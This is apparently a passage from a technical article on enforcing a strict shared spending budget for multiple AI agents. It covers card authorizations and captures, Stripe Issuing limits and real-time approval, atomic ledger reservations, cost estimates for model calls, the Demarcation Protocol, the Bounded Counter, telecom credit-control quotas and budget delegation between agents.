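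A fuel purchase can exceed its hold by a larger amount. The pump requests $1 before the customer fills up, and Stripe holds $100 by default. In the United States, Visa treats the request as an authorization for up to $175, unless the issuer approves a smaller amount. A purchase in a foreign currency can also settle for a different amount than was held, because the amount in the card's own currency isn't final until capture.

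Cancelling the card doesn't prevent any of this. It stops new authorizations, but at Stripe, captures on approved authorizations "always succeed".

The operator can dispute the charge afterwards, but the agents have overspent until the dispute succeeds. Visa's 2023 announcement says its dispute rules cover charges above the authorized amount, charges processed too late and charges that lacked a required authorization. In Stripe's $92 example, the customer disputes the extra $17, which must be done within 110 days of clearing.

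The risk depends on what the agents buy. A shop that sells boxed goods at a posted price has little reason to change the amount, but restaurants, hotels and grocers often do.

### Charges with no hold behind them

A merchant can sometimes collect money without prior authorization. Stripe lists these "force captures" among the transactions that businesses should expect to track. Because the issuer never received a request, it could not check the amount against the balance.

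Visa normally requires approval before a sale is complete, but it exempts purchases below an amount called the floor limit. If a merchant's connection fails, Visa also lets the merchant complete the sale and request authorization within 24 hours, or within 4 days for some kinds of public transport. During that time the issuer still counts the money as available and can approve other purchases with it.

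If the issuer allows it, a chip card and a shop's terminal can approve a small purchase offline, without contacting the issuer, using limits stored on the chip. These limits can restrict how much one card spends offline, but they don't account for spending on the account's other cards. An agent that types a virtual card number into a website doesn't use a chip, so offline approval matters mainly when people share the budget with the agents.

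Stand-in processing matters more for agents that shop online. If an issuer doesn't answer a purchase request within 10 seconds, or 5 in Europe, Visa answers on its behalf. For Stripe cards, these authorizations carry the label `network_fallback`. Stripe holds no money for purchases approved this way, but the merchant may still capture the payment. The network can also approve a purchase that Stripe declined.

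Suppose the issuer is unreachable for a minute, and A, B and C each place a $60 order. If the network approves all three, the balance stays at $100 until the shops collect $180. The network approves or declines according to rules set in advance. Stripe customers with their own range of card numbers can configure these rules, and a strict budget requires setting them to decline.

### Why a spending limit is weaker than a hold

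Issuers also let businesses set spending limits, which are easy to confuse with holds. A hold reduces the money in the account, while a spending limit compares a running total with a figure the business has chosen, such as $100 a month, regardless of the account balance.

Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* warns that Stripe adds up spending "on a best-effort basis" and can take up to 30 seconds to include a purchase in the total. Stripe offers the same controls for agents' cards, according to *Issuing for agents*.

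Suppose A, B and C have cards under a single cardholder with a limit of $100 a month, on an account that contains $5,000. They pay $60 each at 10, 11 and 12 seconds. At 12 seconds, the spending total that Stripe checks against the limit may still be $0, so Stripe can approve all three purchases. This is the same check-then-act race as before, except that Stripe now keeps the stale total. If the account contained only $100, A's hold would leave $40, which is too little for B's or C's purchase.

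A per-purchase limit doesn't have this problem, because it needs only the amount of the purchase in question. It also doesn't restrict the total.

A card's limit covers that card and any cards it replaces, while a cardholder's limit covers all of that person's or company's cards. If the operator creates a separate cardholder for each agent, no card or cardholder limit covers the agents' combined spending.

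If an operator sets no limit, Stripe limits each new card to $500 a day, so three cards could spend $1,500 in a day. Monthly limits reset at midnight UTC, so agents with a $100 monthly limit can spend $100 just before the month ends and another $100 just after. Tips and fees added later can also push the total over a limit.

Stripe also suggests that businesses add up approved purchases themselves and send a notification when spending reaches a threshold, such as 80% of a limit. This gives some warning when purchases are small, but with a $100 budget and $60 purchases, the second purchase takes spending from 60% to 120% of the budget, and the notification comes too late. Whether a delayed total is acceptable depends on how much the agents can spend during the delay.

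### What single-use cards protect against

Businesses can give an agent a virtual card for a single task or session, and Stripe automatically invalidates the card after use. If the card has a per-purchase limit of $60, it restricts both the number and the size of the agent's purchases. It also protects against some repeated requests, because a second payment with the same card should fail.

Like any cap on a single agent, however, such a card doesn't limit what the agents spend together. The operator's software should therefore reserve $60 in its own ledger before creating each card, and refuse to create the card if the budget doesn't have $60 left to reserve. The card then gives the agent access to money that is already reserved.

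If agent A never uses the card, the software has to cancel it before releasing the $60. Otherwise, B could reserve the released money while A still had a working card. After cancelling the card, the software should also check for an approved purchase that the shop hasn't captured yet, since cancellation won't stop the capture.

### Making the real-time approval atomic

Funding the account with exactly $100 is the simplest protection, but it gives the whole account a single budget. A company that runs many budgets from the same account needs to itself approve or decline each purchase, which some issuers allow.

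At Stripe, the business provides a web address for approval requests. Stripe first checks the funds, the card and the configured limits. If the purchase passes, Stripe sends the business's server an `issuing_authorization.request` message, and the server approves or refuses the purchase. According to Stripe, the message contains the merchant, the amount and any labels the business attached to the card, such as the agent's name or the order number. The server can therefore use a label to identify which budget to charge.

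The timeout is 2 seconds by default, after which Stripe decides according to the business's settings. Two seconds is enough time for a database update but too short for a language model to reconsider a purchase, so the agent has to finish comparing suppliers before it submits the card details. If a business hasn't set up an approval address, Stripe approves any purchase that passes its own checks.

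The approval request doesn't prevent the race by itself, because the server could still read $100 for all three agents before it records any approval. The business has to add a shared ledger and reserve the money in one step before replying:

```
on issuing_authorization.request (request r, amount m):
    in one transaction:
        if r already has an answer: return that answer
        add m to reserved, only if spent + reserved + m <= limit
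        store r with the answer: approve if a row changed, else decline
    commit, then send the answer
```

All the server's processes have to use the same ledger row for the budget, whichever card an agent uses. Cards from different issuers can share the budget too, if each issuer offers real-time approval and each approval server uses that row.

The ledger must identify each request separately. An incremental request includes the identifier of the original authorization, so a server that detects duplicates by that identifier alone would treat the hotel's request for an extra $20 as a repeat of its $100 request. It would return the old approval without reserving the extra $20.

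The server's reply isn't always the final decision, either. If A's reservation commits but the reply takes 3 seconds, Stripe may already have declined the purchase, and $60 stays reserved for nothing. If the timeout setting is to approve, A may pay $60 that the ledger hasn't recorded. For a strict limit, the business should set timeouts to decline, and it should always update the ledger from the messages that follow:

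| Message from Stripe | What the ledger should do |
|---|---|
| `issuing_authorization.created`, declined | Release any reservation for the purchase |
| `issuing_authorization.created`, approved without the server's answer | Add a reservation, even if it exceeds the limit |
| `issuing_authorization.updated`, with a lower amount or the status `reversed` | Release the difference |
| `issuing_authorization.updated`, with the status `expired` | Release the money, but keep the record in case of a late capture |
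| `issuing_transaction.created` | Settle the captured amount, even if it exceeds the reservation |

The ledger needs the rows that let it exceed its limit because it no longer controls the money. TigerBeetle can reject a post for more than the reserved amount because the transfer happens inside its own database. If a merchant captures $92 on a $75 hold, leaving out the extra $17 would make the ledger wrong, and another agent might then spend that $17 again. The ledger should record the full charge. If that makes the available budget negative, it should decline further purchases until a refund arrives or someone raises the limit.

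## How much should be reserved when the final price is unknown?

A ledger can enforce a strict limit only if every reservation covers the most that the operation can cost. For example, if an online grocer collects $69 on a $60 reservation, the agents can exceed a shared budget of $100 even though their reservations totaled no more than $100.

Reserving more can block purchases that the budget could have covered. If A reserves $75 for a $60 item to allow for delivery charges, the ledger rejects C's $35 purchase. If A's bill then comes to $62, both purchases would have fit within the budget.

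Shops usually show a total before the buyer pays, so the gap between the reserved amount and the final price tends to be small. The gap can be large for calls to a language model, because nobody knows the length of the reply in advance.

### What each error costs

Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An agent sends a prompt of 10,000 tokens, which costs $0.02, and allows a reply of up to 28,000 tokens, which could cost $0.28. The maximum charge is $0.30. The model writes only 3,000 tokens, so the call costs $0.05.

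If each operation reserves *r* from a budget *B*, at most *B*/*r* operations, rounded down, can run at once. With a $10 budget and a $0.30 reservation, 33 calls can run together, although 200 would fit at their actual cost of $0.05 each. Those 33 calls tie up $9.90 for work that will cost $1.65.

Most of this loss is delay. Each call returns $0.25 to the budget when it settles, so agents calling one at a time could make 195 calls before the available budget fell below $0.30. If they start as many calls as the ledger allows, wait for all of them to settle and repeat, the same 195 calls take 23 rounds. The amount left over is always less than one reservation. The loss becomes permanent if the work has a deadline or the software doesn't retry refused calls. If a single reservation exceeds the whole budget, no calls can run.

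Reserving too little is worse for a strict limit. With a reservation of $0.05, the ledger admits all 200 calls. If one in ten reaches its cap, the agents spend $15, and if all of them do, the agents spend $60. In general, *k* open operations with a reservation *r* and a maximum charge *m* can cost up to *k*(*m* − *r*) more than the ledger has set aside for them. The ledger will refuse new calls once the large charges settle, but by then all 200 are running.

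Amazon Bedrock, a service for running models, can reserve too much or too little when it applies its quota of tokens per minute. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, the service first deducts the prompt plus `max_tokens`, the cap on the reply, and later returns what the request didn't use. For some models, however, each output token counts five times in the final figure but only once in the first deduction. In AWS's example, a request ends up using 9,000 tokens of quota, but the first deduction is 36,000 with a cap of 32,000 and 5,250 with a cap of 1,250.

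Ten such requests would fit in a quota of 90,000. If they all arrive together, the high cap admits two. The low cap admits 17, and those 17 end up using 153,000. AWS recommends the low cap because more requests can run at once. That makes sense for a traffic quota, but it would overspend a money budget by 70%, so the ledger has to price reserved output tokens at the same rate as the final bill.

### How close the estimates come

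Khan's default estimator, "static", counts the bytes in the request. A token is normally at least one byte of text, so this count is high enough for most prompts. For Anthropic's models the estimator doubles the count, because the provider can add its own text, such as expanded tool descriptions. The undoubled count was too low by a factor of 1.88 in the worst case Khan observed. The estimator then adds the longest reply the cap allows.

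English text averages about four bytes per token, so the 10,000-token prompt above would count as 80,000 tokens after doubling. The reservation would rise from $0.30 to $0.44, and only 22 calls could run at the same time.

Khan's summary says that the static estimator reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. The paper also gives several other figures:

| Estimator | Reserved amount ÷ actual cost | What the figure describes |
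|---|---|---|
| Static | 6.20 | Mean of 5,190 calls |
| Static | 2.51 | Median of the same calls |
| Static | About 3.9 | Calculated from 25.5% "capital efficiency", apparently on 100 prompts |
| Static | 5.64 | One live run with 22 completed calls |
| Adaptive | 2.11 | Median; equivalent to 47.5% capital efficiency |
| Direct token counting | 1.0–1.1 | Approximate, with a delay of 939–1,749 ms per spend |

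The median of 2.51 lies outside the headline range, which probably runs from 3.9 to the mean of 6.20, though Khan doesn't explain it. Half of the calls reserve no more than 2.51 times what they cost, but the mean is much higher, which implies that a minority reserve many times their cost.

Comparing "4–6×" for the static estimator with "2.11×" for the adaptive one is misleading because the second figure is a median. Judged by medians, the adaptive estimator reserves about 16% less than the static one. Judged by capital efficiency, it reserves about 46% less and lets nearly twice as many calls run at once. It is unclear which comparison is fairer, because the paper lists both medians under the 5,190 calls in one table and links the efficiency figures to 100 prompts in another.

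For planning, an operator needs the total reserved divided by the total spent, which can differ from the mean of the per-call ratios. Suppose one call reserves $0.10 and costs $0.01, and another reserves $2 and costs $1. The ratios are 10 and 2, so their mean is 6, but together the calls reserved $2.10 and cost $1.01, a ratio of about 2.1.

The live run used one agent with 40 tasks, a budget of $0.05 and replies of at most 100 tokens. The software completed 22 tasks, spent $0.0404 and refused the other 18. The remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost, but it was too little for another reservation. Khan cautions that the 5.64 comes from the estimator's own figures, not from a bill.

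Another of his tests, on one task with a Claude model and a budget of $0.0054, produced both errors. A coarser estimator reserved too little, and the agent spent 168% of the budget. The byte-counting version reserved too much and blocked the agent's calls, so the agent spent nothing. In separate runs without a budget, under somewhat different settings, the model finished the task for about $0.0036, which would have been within the budget.

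In direct token counting, the software asks the provider how many tokens the prompt contains. AWS's *Count Tokens API supported for Anthropic’s Claude models now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) describes a service that returns this count before the model runs. Khan found that direct counting added 939 to 1,749 ms to each spend on average, and his table of recommendations gives a wider range of roughly 700 to 3,900 ms. The software can count the tokens before it reserves anything, so the wait doesn't tie up money.

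However, the service counts only the prompt. In the $0.30 example, an exact count determines the $0.02 for input but leaves the $0.28 for output uncertain. A ratio near 1.0 is plausible if replies come close to their cap or if the comparison covers only input. An operator whose agents have generous caps is unlikely to see one.

### Reasoning tokens, paid tools and cancelled replies

The software can calculate a maximum charge for models that produce hidden reasoning tokens, provided that it sets an output cap and reserves for all of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that `max_output_tokens` limits reasoning and visible output together, and Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes `max_tokens` in the same way. Khan concludes that his bound doesn't hold for these models because he assumes, contrary to this documentation, that the cap doesn't cover reasoning tokens.

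Reasoning models make it impractical to reserve an amount close to the actual cost. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and suggests allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. At $10 per million tokens, that is a reservation of $0.25. A simple question that needs 800 tokens would cost $0.008, about one thirtieth as much. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on tasks with extended reasoning.

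Lowering the cap reduces the reservation, but the model may then reach the cap while still reasoning. If it does, the agent stays within budget but pays for the input and the reasoning and may get no visible answer. A second attempt needs a new reservation.

A reservation should be based on the cap on total output, because other settings that look like caps aren't strict. OpenAI's effort setting only guides how much a model reasons. Anthropic's older `budget_tokens` setting is "a target rather than a strict cap", according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. A reservation based on either could be too small, although Khan recommends both as limits that the provider enforces.

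The software also can't work out the bill from the text it receives. For some Claude models, Anthropic returns a summary of the reasoning but charges for the full version. Past bills aren't a safe guide after a model change either. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns that a request that ran without reasoning on Claude Sonnet 4.6 can produce billed reasoning on a newer model, even if the developer doesn't change the request. A reservation based on the token cap would still cover the added reasoning, as long as it uses the new model's prices.

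A cap on output tokens doesn't limit the number of paid tool calls, so the software has to cap those as well. If the model can run web searches at $0.01 each, ten of them would add $0.10 to the $0.30 maximum. A tool's results also become part of the next prompt, so nobody can price a multi-step task at the start. It is easier to reserve for each request separately, once its prompt is complete. If a tool has no maximum price, no finite reservation can guarantee that spending stays within the limit.

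Providers often send a reply as the model writes it, with the usage figures at the end, so an agent that cancels a reply early may never receive those figures. The provider may also have generated more tokens than the agent received. Settling based on the text received could therefore release money that the provider will later collect. The output cap still limits the charge, so the software should keep the whole reservation until it can check the bill.

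### Ways to reserve less

The five usual remedies suit different kinds of purchase. A shop can state an item's price in advance but can't sell part of the item, while a model call has no fixed price but can stop at almost any length.

| Remedy | $60 item from a shop | Call to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Price quote before purchase | Works if the shop honours the quote | Covers the prompt, but not the reply |
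| Cap on a single call or order | Works if the shop accepts a maximum price | Works |
| Topping up the reservation | Works only before the agent commits | Usually needs a second request |
| Partial approval | Rarely useful | Works with a shorter reply |
| Early return of the remainder | Works once the shop can charge no more | Works once the usage figures are final |

For goods, agents should get a price quote wherever they can. If A waits for a checkout total of $66 including delivery, it can reserve exactly that amount, and C's $32 purchase still fits. Getting the quote before reserving also avoids holding money while the agent compares suppliers. The software must then make sure the order can't cost more than the quote, which could happen if the quote has expired.

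For model calls, the main limit on the final price is the cap on reply tokens. The provider enforces it, so a bug in the agent's software can't produce a longer reply than the request allowed. But the cap doesn't limit the number of requests, and the software must multiply it by the right price to get an amount of money. Every request should set the cap explicitly, because the provider may otherwise assume a much larger value. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, for example, describes a quota check that uses the model's own maximum when a request sets no cap.

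Topping up starts with a small reservation and adds to it if the operation needs more. If the agents in the $10 example first allow 4,000 output tokens, for a maximum charge of $0.06 per call, 166 calls can run at once instead of 33. Suppose nine calls in ten finish for $0.05 each, and the tenth reaches the cap and costs $0.06. It then has to start again with the $0.30 reservation, and the second attempt costs $0.15. The average cost per task is $0.066, compared with $0.060 if every task had the high cap from the start. Running up to five times as many calls at once is often worth paying 10% more, but the tradeoff gets worse quickly if many calls need a second attempt.

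An operation that requests more money partway through must be able to stop if the ledger refuses. A model call with a cap stops by itself, but a hotel can request an incremental authorization after the guest has already run up the bill, when a refusal is too late to prevent the spending. Agents shouldn't hold reserved money while waiting for more, because they can deadlock if each is waiting for another to release its reservation.

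Partial approval helps most when the budget is nearly empty. If $0.12 remains, the ledger can approve that amount instead of refusing the $0.30 request. The prompt costs $0.02, which leaves $0.10 for output, or 10,000 tokens. The agent lowers its output cap to 10,000 tokens, still well above a typical reply of 3,000.

Returning the unused part of a reservation promptly has little downside and suits nearly every system. Microsoft's *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas* gives an example from Databricks, a data platform, in which the service reserves 500 output tokens, the model uses 350, and the other 150 are immediately available to other requests. Delay reduces the number of calls agents can start. If a fresh $10 budget allows 33 calls to run at once and each takes 20 seconds, agents can start about 99 calls a minute. If the usage figures arrive 40 seconds after the reply, each reservation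 stays open for a minute, and the rate falls to 33 calls a minute.

But the ledger can't safely return reserved money while the model is still writing, because a reply that has reached 3,000 tokens may still use the other 25,000.

Early return also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan simulated a provider that reports only half of each charge, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their budget. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded its budget, by 138% on average. In a similar run with the same underreporting, correcting the ledger against the true charges after every third call reduced the number of overspent sessions to 593 and the average excess to 23%. An operator could avoid the problem by never returning the remainder, but then $10 would buy 33 calls instead of 195. It is better to return the remainder and regularly check the ledger against the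 provider's bills, unless the provider's reports are known to be unreliable.

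## Can the budget be divided in advance so that agents need not ask?

Agents can spend without asking if each has an allowance that nobody else can use and the allowances add up to no more than the budget. If each agent stays within its allowance, total spending can't exceed the budget. This is true even when agents' purchases overlap, because no agent relies on a balance that another agent can change.

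Limits that add up to more than the budget, like the $60 caps and single-use cards discussed earlier, don't protect it. Even rounding can push the total over a $100 budget, since three allowances of $33.33 add up to $99.99 but three of $33.34 add up to $100.02.

Each allowance is itself a budget, so it still needs an atomic check if its agent makes several purchases at once. The software also has to save what each agent has spent, or a restart could restore A's full $33.33 and let A spend it again.

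### What fixed shares do to a $60 purchase

If the operator splits the $100 equally among A, B and C, each has $33.33 and none can make a $60 purchase. The whole budget goes unspent, although it would have covered one purchase. When a budget *B* is split equally among *n* agents, the largest possible purchase is *B*/*n*, which falls to $10 for ten agents.

Smaller purchases waste much less:

| Price of each purchase | Purchases from three $33.33 shares | Purchases from one $100 ledger |
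|---|---|---|
| $1 | 99 | 100 |
| $6 | 15 | 16 |
| $30 | 3 | 3 |
| $60 | 0 | 1 |

In the table, all three agents keep buying until they run out. If only A has work to do, it stops after spending its third, and the other $66.67 goes unspent.

Unequal shares can help if the operator knows what each agent will buy. Giving A $60 and C $40 covers A's purchase and C's $35 alternative. But if A's supplier turns out to have no stock, B can't use the $60 unless the software can move it.

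### Moving an allowance safely

*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) describes how two database sites can adjust their shares of a budget while both continue to work. O'Neil's earlier escrow method dealt with a single database. In the protocol, each site stores its own spending and its limit, and can spend up to that limit without contacting the other site.

The protocol depends on the order of the changes. Lowering a limit is always safe, because it can only reduce the total that the sites may spend. Raising a limit is unsafe until another site has lowered its own by the same amount. Suppose A has a limit of $40 and B has $60, neither has spent anything, and A wants to make its $60 purchase:

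| Step | A's limit | B's limit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks B for $20 | $40 | $60 | $100 |
| B lowers its limit and sends A a message | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| A receives the message and raises its limit | $60 | $40 | $100 |

If A raised its limit first, the limits would add up to $120 until B lowered its own, and the two agents could spend all of it. Having B lower its limit first avoids this, because the sum may then fall below the budget but never exceeds it. Neither agent can spend the $20 if B's message to A is lost.

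If agent A asks agent B for part of its budget, B may refuse or give less, and it can't lower its limit below what it has already spent. Both agents can keep spending within their current limits during the exchange, so neither has to lock the other's records.

The messages contain changes ("raise your limit by $20") rather than new limits, so they can arrive in any order, and B can send several without waiting for a reply. But if A applied the same message twice, its limit would rise to $80 and the sum of the limits to $120, so each transfer needs an idempotency key.

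Under the protocol, the operator decides when to move money and how much. A site might request money when it nears its limit, or offer some when it has plenty. A common choice is to split the unused money evenly, but two sites may request money from each other at the same time. In one of the paper's examples, this happens when A has used 36 of its limit of 40 and B has used 50 of 60. Each gives away half of what it has left, so A ends up with a limit of 43 and B with 57. The limits still add up to 100, although handling the requests one after the other, in either order, would have produced different limits.

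With three or more sites, the one that lowers its limit must specify which site may use the money. Otherwise A and B could both claim what C gives up. The money can also end up in pieces that are too small. If A and B both want $60 and each collects half of C's share, they have about $50 each and neither can buy, although the budget would cover one of them. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina suggest that a central site may be easier when several sites have to agree on a division. Agents would need that site only to move allowances, not to spend.

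Money moved for one purchase can also go to another. If A's software cancels the $60 purchase, requests $20 and retries later, another of A's purchases may use the $20 before the retry. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina suggest reserving the transferred amount for the purchase that needed it.

The same rules let someone change the budget itself. In the paper's example, headquarters stores a project's budget of 20 and the project site stores its expenses. Both limits are set at 10, so the project can spend up to 10 and headquarters can cut the budget to as low as 10 without asking each other. For a deeper cut, the project must first lower its limit.

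The researchers compared their protocol with two-phase commit, in which both sites must agree before a transaction takes effect. They estimated that their protocol would respond in 228 ms even if every transaction first had to negotiate a new limit, compared with 340 ms for two-phase commit. These figures are illustrative because they come from a formula with assumed times, including 100 ms for a message to arrive, rather than from measurements.

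### The Bounded Counter

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes the Bounded Counter, a record of allowances that tolerates both lost and repeated messages. Each site has a replica, its own copy of the whole record, and the sites exchange these copies from time to time. A "right" is permission to spend one unit, here one dollar.

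For *n* replicas, the record contains two structures:

- *R*, a matrix with *n* rows and *n* columns. *R*[*i*][*j*] is the total that replica *i* has ever transferred to replica *j*. On the diagonal, *R*[*i*][*i*] is the total that was created at replica *i*.
- *U*, a vector with *n* entries. *U*[*i*] is the total that replica *i* has ever used.

Replica *i* works out its own rights as follows:

```
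rights(i) =  R[i][i]                          created here
           + sum of R[j][i] for all j ≠ i     received from others
           − sum of R[i][j] for all j ≠ i     given to others
           − U[i]                             used here
```

It may spend or transfer an amount only if it has at least that many rights. The budget remaining overall is the sum of the diagonal minus the sum of *U*. (The original version also adds a constant for counters whose lowest permitted value isn't zero.)

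Suppose the $100 starts at A's replica, which transfers $30 to B and $30 to C:

| | To A | To B | To C | Used (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| From B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A has 100 + 0 − 60 − 0 = $40, and B and C have $30 each. A now wants to make its $60 purchase, so it asks B for $20. Later, C needs $5 more for its $35 item. The table shows the rights that each replica calculates for itself:

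| Step | Entry that changes | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | $40 | $30 | $30 | $100 |
| B transfers $20 to A | *R*[B][A] = 20 | $40 | $10 | $30 | $80 |
| A receives B's copy | | $60 | $10 | $30 | $100 |
| A spends $60 | *U*[A] = 60 | $0 | $10 | $30 | $40 |
| B transfers $5 to C, which receives the copy | *R*[B][C] = 5 | $0 | $5 | $35 | $40 |
| C spends $35 | *U*[C] = 35 | $0 | $5 | $0 | $5 |

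When a replica receives another's copy, it keeps the larger of the two numbers for each entry. This works because only replica *i* changes row *i* of *R* and entry *i* of *U*, and those numbers never fall, so the larger number is always the newer one. If A receives B's copy twice, it sets *R*[B][A] to 20 the first time, and the second copy has no effect.

The same property prevents overspending. A replica's record always includes what it has spent and given away, because it made those changes itself, but may not yet include what others have given it. Its figure for its own rights can therefore be too low, as A's is in the second step, but never too high. Balegas and colleagues sketch this argument and also checked a formal specification with a tool that found no violation in the cases it generated.

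Each replica still has to process its own purchases one at a time, or two purchases could use the same rights. An atomic check in the replica's local database is enough to prevent this.

The Bounded Counter has no built-in reservations, but a developer can add them. To reserve a maximum charge of $60, A's replica adds 60 to *U*[A]. If the purchase settles at $57, the replica adds the unused $3 to *R*[A][A], which makes it available to A again. The developer must also keep a separate list of open reservations so that each one settles only once.

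Replicas also transfer rights in the background. A replica that is running low requests rights from one that has more, asking for half the difference between them. The sender never transfers more than half of what it has. If an operation needs more rights than its replica has, the developer can have it fail or wait while the replica fetches rights from another. Each request states how many rights the replica has already received from the sender, so the sender can ignore repeated requests.

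Background sharing suits small purchases but can prevent large ones. If all three agents have $33.33, a background request from A gets nothing because the balances are equal. If A has already collected $60 for a purchase and B has $20, a background request from B takes $20 from A, which can then no longer make the purchase. A's software should therefore reserve the $60 as soon as A has collected it.

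The full matrix also grows quickly. Three replicas need 12 numbers, but 1,000 agents with a replica each would need about a million in every copy. Balegas and colleagues describe a smaller version in which each of *n* replicas stores about 4*n* numbers, or 4,000 for 1,000 agents. Giving each machine or data center one replica for its agents to share is usually simpler.

### What the Bounded Counter's tests measured

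The researchers built the counter on Riak, a database that stores copies of data in several places, and ran it in three Amazon data centers, two in the United States and one in Europe. A message between two data centers and its reply took between 80 and 163 ms, depending on the pair. In one version of the counter they tested, each client updates the stored record itself. In the other, a server in each data center handles all the updates to a given counter and can write many of them to the database at once.

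They compared these with two ordinary counters. The "strong" counter was stored only in the eastern United States, and a write to it failed if another client had changed the record since the writer read it. The "weak" counter had a copy in every data center, and clients read the value and then subtracted from it in a separate step, as A, B and C did in the original race.

| Counter | Limit held | Latency under light load | Throughput on a single counter |
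|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | Low everywhere | About 3,000 decrements per second at most |
| Strong | Yes | Low nearby, high from other regions | Fell as load rose; half of operations failed with 100 clients and 90% with 200 |
| Bounded Counter, client version | Yes | Low everywhere | Three times the strong counter's, but also fell as load rose |
| Bounded Counter, server version | Yes | About 2 ms above the other local options | Higher than the weak counter's |

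The latency result is the most useful one here. A client in Europe that uses the strong counter waits for at least one round trip across the Atlantic, which took about 96 ms. With the Bounded Counter, it waits only for its own data center. The saving comes from dividing the allowances in advance, so it should carry over to other databases.

The server version had higher throughput than the weak counter only because it combined many updates into one write. Without this, its throughput was much lower, and Balegas and colleagues point out that the weak counter could combine its writes too.

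In those throughput tests, the counter started at a billion, so no replica ran short. In another test, five clients used up a counter that started at 6,000. Most operations were fast, but a few were slow because a replica had to fetch rights, and these slow operations became more frequent toward the end. Once nothing was left, the replicas refused requests quickly without contacting each other.

These tests resemble agents making many small payments from a large budget. They are a poor guide to how long A would wait to make a $60 purchase from a $100 budget, since almost every purchase that large would need a transfer first.

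If the connection between two data centers fails, agents on both sides can keep spending the rights they have, but no rights can move between the data centers. Even when the connection works, no replica can reliably report the exact remaining budget, because its copies of the other rows may be out of date.

### How prepaid phone networks hand out quotas

Phone companies face the same problem when a prepaid customer downloads a file during a call and both services draw on one account. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), an internet standard also known as RFC 8506, describes a central account that network equipment can spend from in portions. The equipment therefore doesn't have to request credit for every second of a call.

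The exchange has four parts:

1. **Grant.** Before the service starts, the equipment asks the account server for credit. The server works out the price, reserves money from the account and returns a quota, such as a number of minutes or megabytes. The equipment then measures usage itself.
2. **Validity time.** The server can attach a time limit in seconds. When it expires, the equipment has to report what the customer has used, even if some of the quota is left.
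3. **Renewal.** When the quota runs out or its time expires, the equipment reports the usage and requests more. The server deducts the amount used and may reserve a new quota.
4. **Return.** When the service ends, the equipment sends a final report. The server deducts the last usage and returns the rest of the reservation to the account.

Suppose the account contains $10, calls cost $0.10 a minute, and data costs $1 a megabyte:

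| Event | Spent | Reserved in quotas | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| The call gets 20 minutes | $0 | $2 | $8 |
| The download gets 3 MB | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| The call uses its 20 minutes and gets 20 more | $2 | $5 | $3 |
| The download ends after 1 MB | $3 | $2 | $5 |

The columns are the same as in the ledger algorithm, but one reservation now covers many small charges. An agent can reserve budget for model calls in the same way. In the earlier example, a call can cost up to $0.30 and usually costs $0.05. An agent with a $1 quota from the ledger can make 15 calls at the usual cost, one after another, before the remainder falls below $0.30 and it contacts the ledger once to renew. Reserving and settling each call separately would have taken 30 ledger transactions.

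Quotas leave more money idle. Ten agents with $1 quotas tie up an entire $10 budget before any of them spends anything, and an eleventh gets nothing. Smaller quotas tie up less money but need more frequent renewals, so the ledger should probably reduce quota sizes as the budget runs down.

The standard has two features that reduce the stranding. The server can prompt the equipment to report early and reapply for credit, so that it recovers unused money before the validity time expires. It can also combine the quotas of several services in one session into a pool. Bertz and colleagues introduce pools to avoid "credit fragmentation", in which many small reservations compete for the same account. The equipment multiplies each service's usage by a factor that reflects its price. If one service costs $1 a megabyte and another $0.50, the factors could be 10 and 5. The equipment must request more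 credit once the combined total reaches the pool's size. Agents on one machine could share a quota in the same way, using a local lock to protect it.

If a price is about to rise, the standard recommends setting the quota as though the customer will use all of it at the higher price. This is the same maximum-charge rule, and agents need it whenever a provider can change its prices while a quota is in use.

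A quota on its own is less strict than the ledger's invariant. Bertz and colleagues note that the usage the equipment reports may exceed the quota it received. The customer can also keep using the service while the equipment waits for a renewal. The new quota then covers that usage, but if the server refuses to renew, no reserved money covers it. An agent under a strict limit should stop spending when it reports its usage and wait for the new quota, or renew early enough to avoid waiting.

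The standard also includes a balance check, but it reserves nothing, so the credit may be gone by the time the charge is made.

### Splitting a budget when agents delegate

When a coordinating agent hands a task to another agent, it often hands over part of its budget too. In *Concordat*, the child agent's allowance comes out of the parent's budget, so a coordinator that has $100 and gives $60 to agent A and $35 to agent C has $5 left. The same rule applies to tokens and tool calls. If the parent has a limit on something, the child must have one too.

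An early version, 0.0.3, accepted negative amounts, so a coordinator with $100 could give a child −$50 and be left with $150. The two allowances still added up to $100, so a test that checked only the sum would have passed. But the child can't spend a negative amount to offset the extra $50, so the coordinator could overspend the shared budget by that much.

The sum rule must therefore also require that no allowance is negative. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and non-negative. Software that moves rights between Bounded Counter replicas should do the same, because a transfer of −$20 would pass if the software checked only whether the sender has enough.

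The same version also fixed an error that let agents keep running after their dollar budget had run out. The software still has no built-in model prices, so the developer's own code has to record the dollar cost, and the run stops when the budget reaches zero. A child with $0.02 left could therefore start a call that costs $0.30, unless the developer's code reserves the maximum charge first. A correct split limits the total only if every child also stays within its own part.

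When a child finishes, its unused allowance should go back to the parent. The software has to close the child's budget before it adds the money back, or the parent and child could both spend it.

A developer can also bypass a correct split by accident, for example by passing the original $100 budget to two agents instead of splitting it. Khan uses the programming language Rust to catch such mistakes before the program runs. In Rust, a value can have a single owner. When the owner passes it on, the compiler rejects any later line in which the old owner tries to use it:

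```
delegate(agent_b, allowance);    // the allowance now belongs to B
pay(allowance, 60);              // compile error: it has moved
```

Khan's budget type also can't be copied, so two agents can't each receive the full amount. The program can discard an unused allowance, which makes that money unavailable but can't cause overspending.

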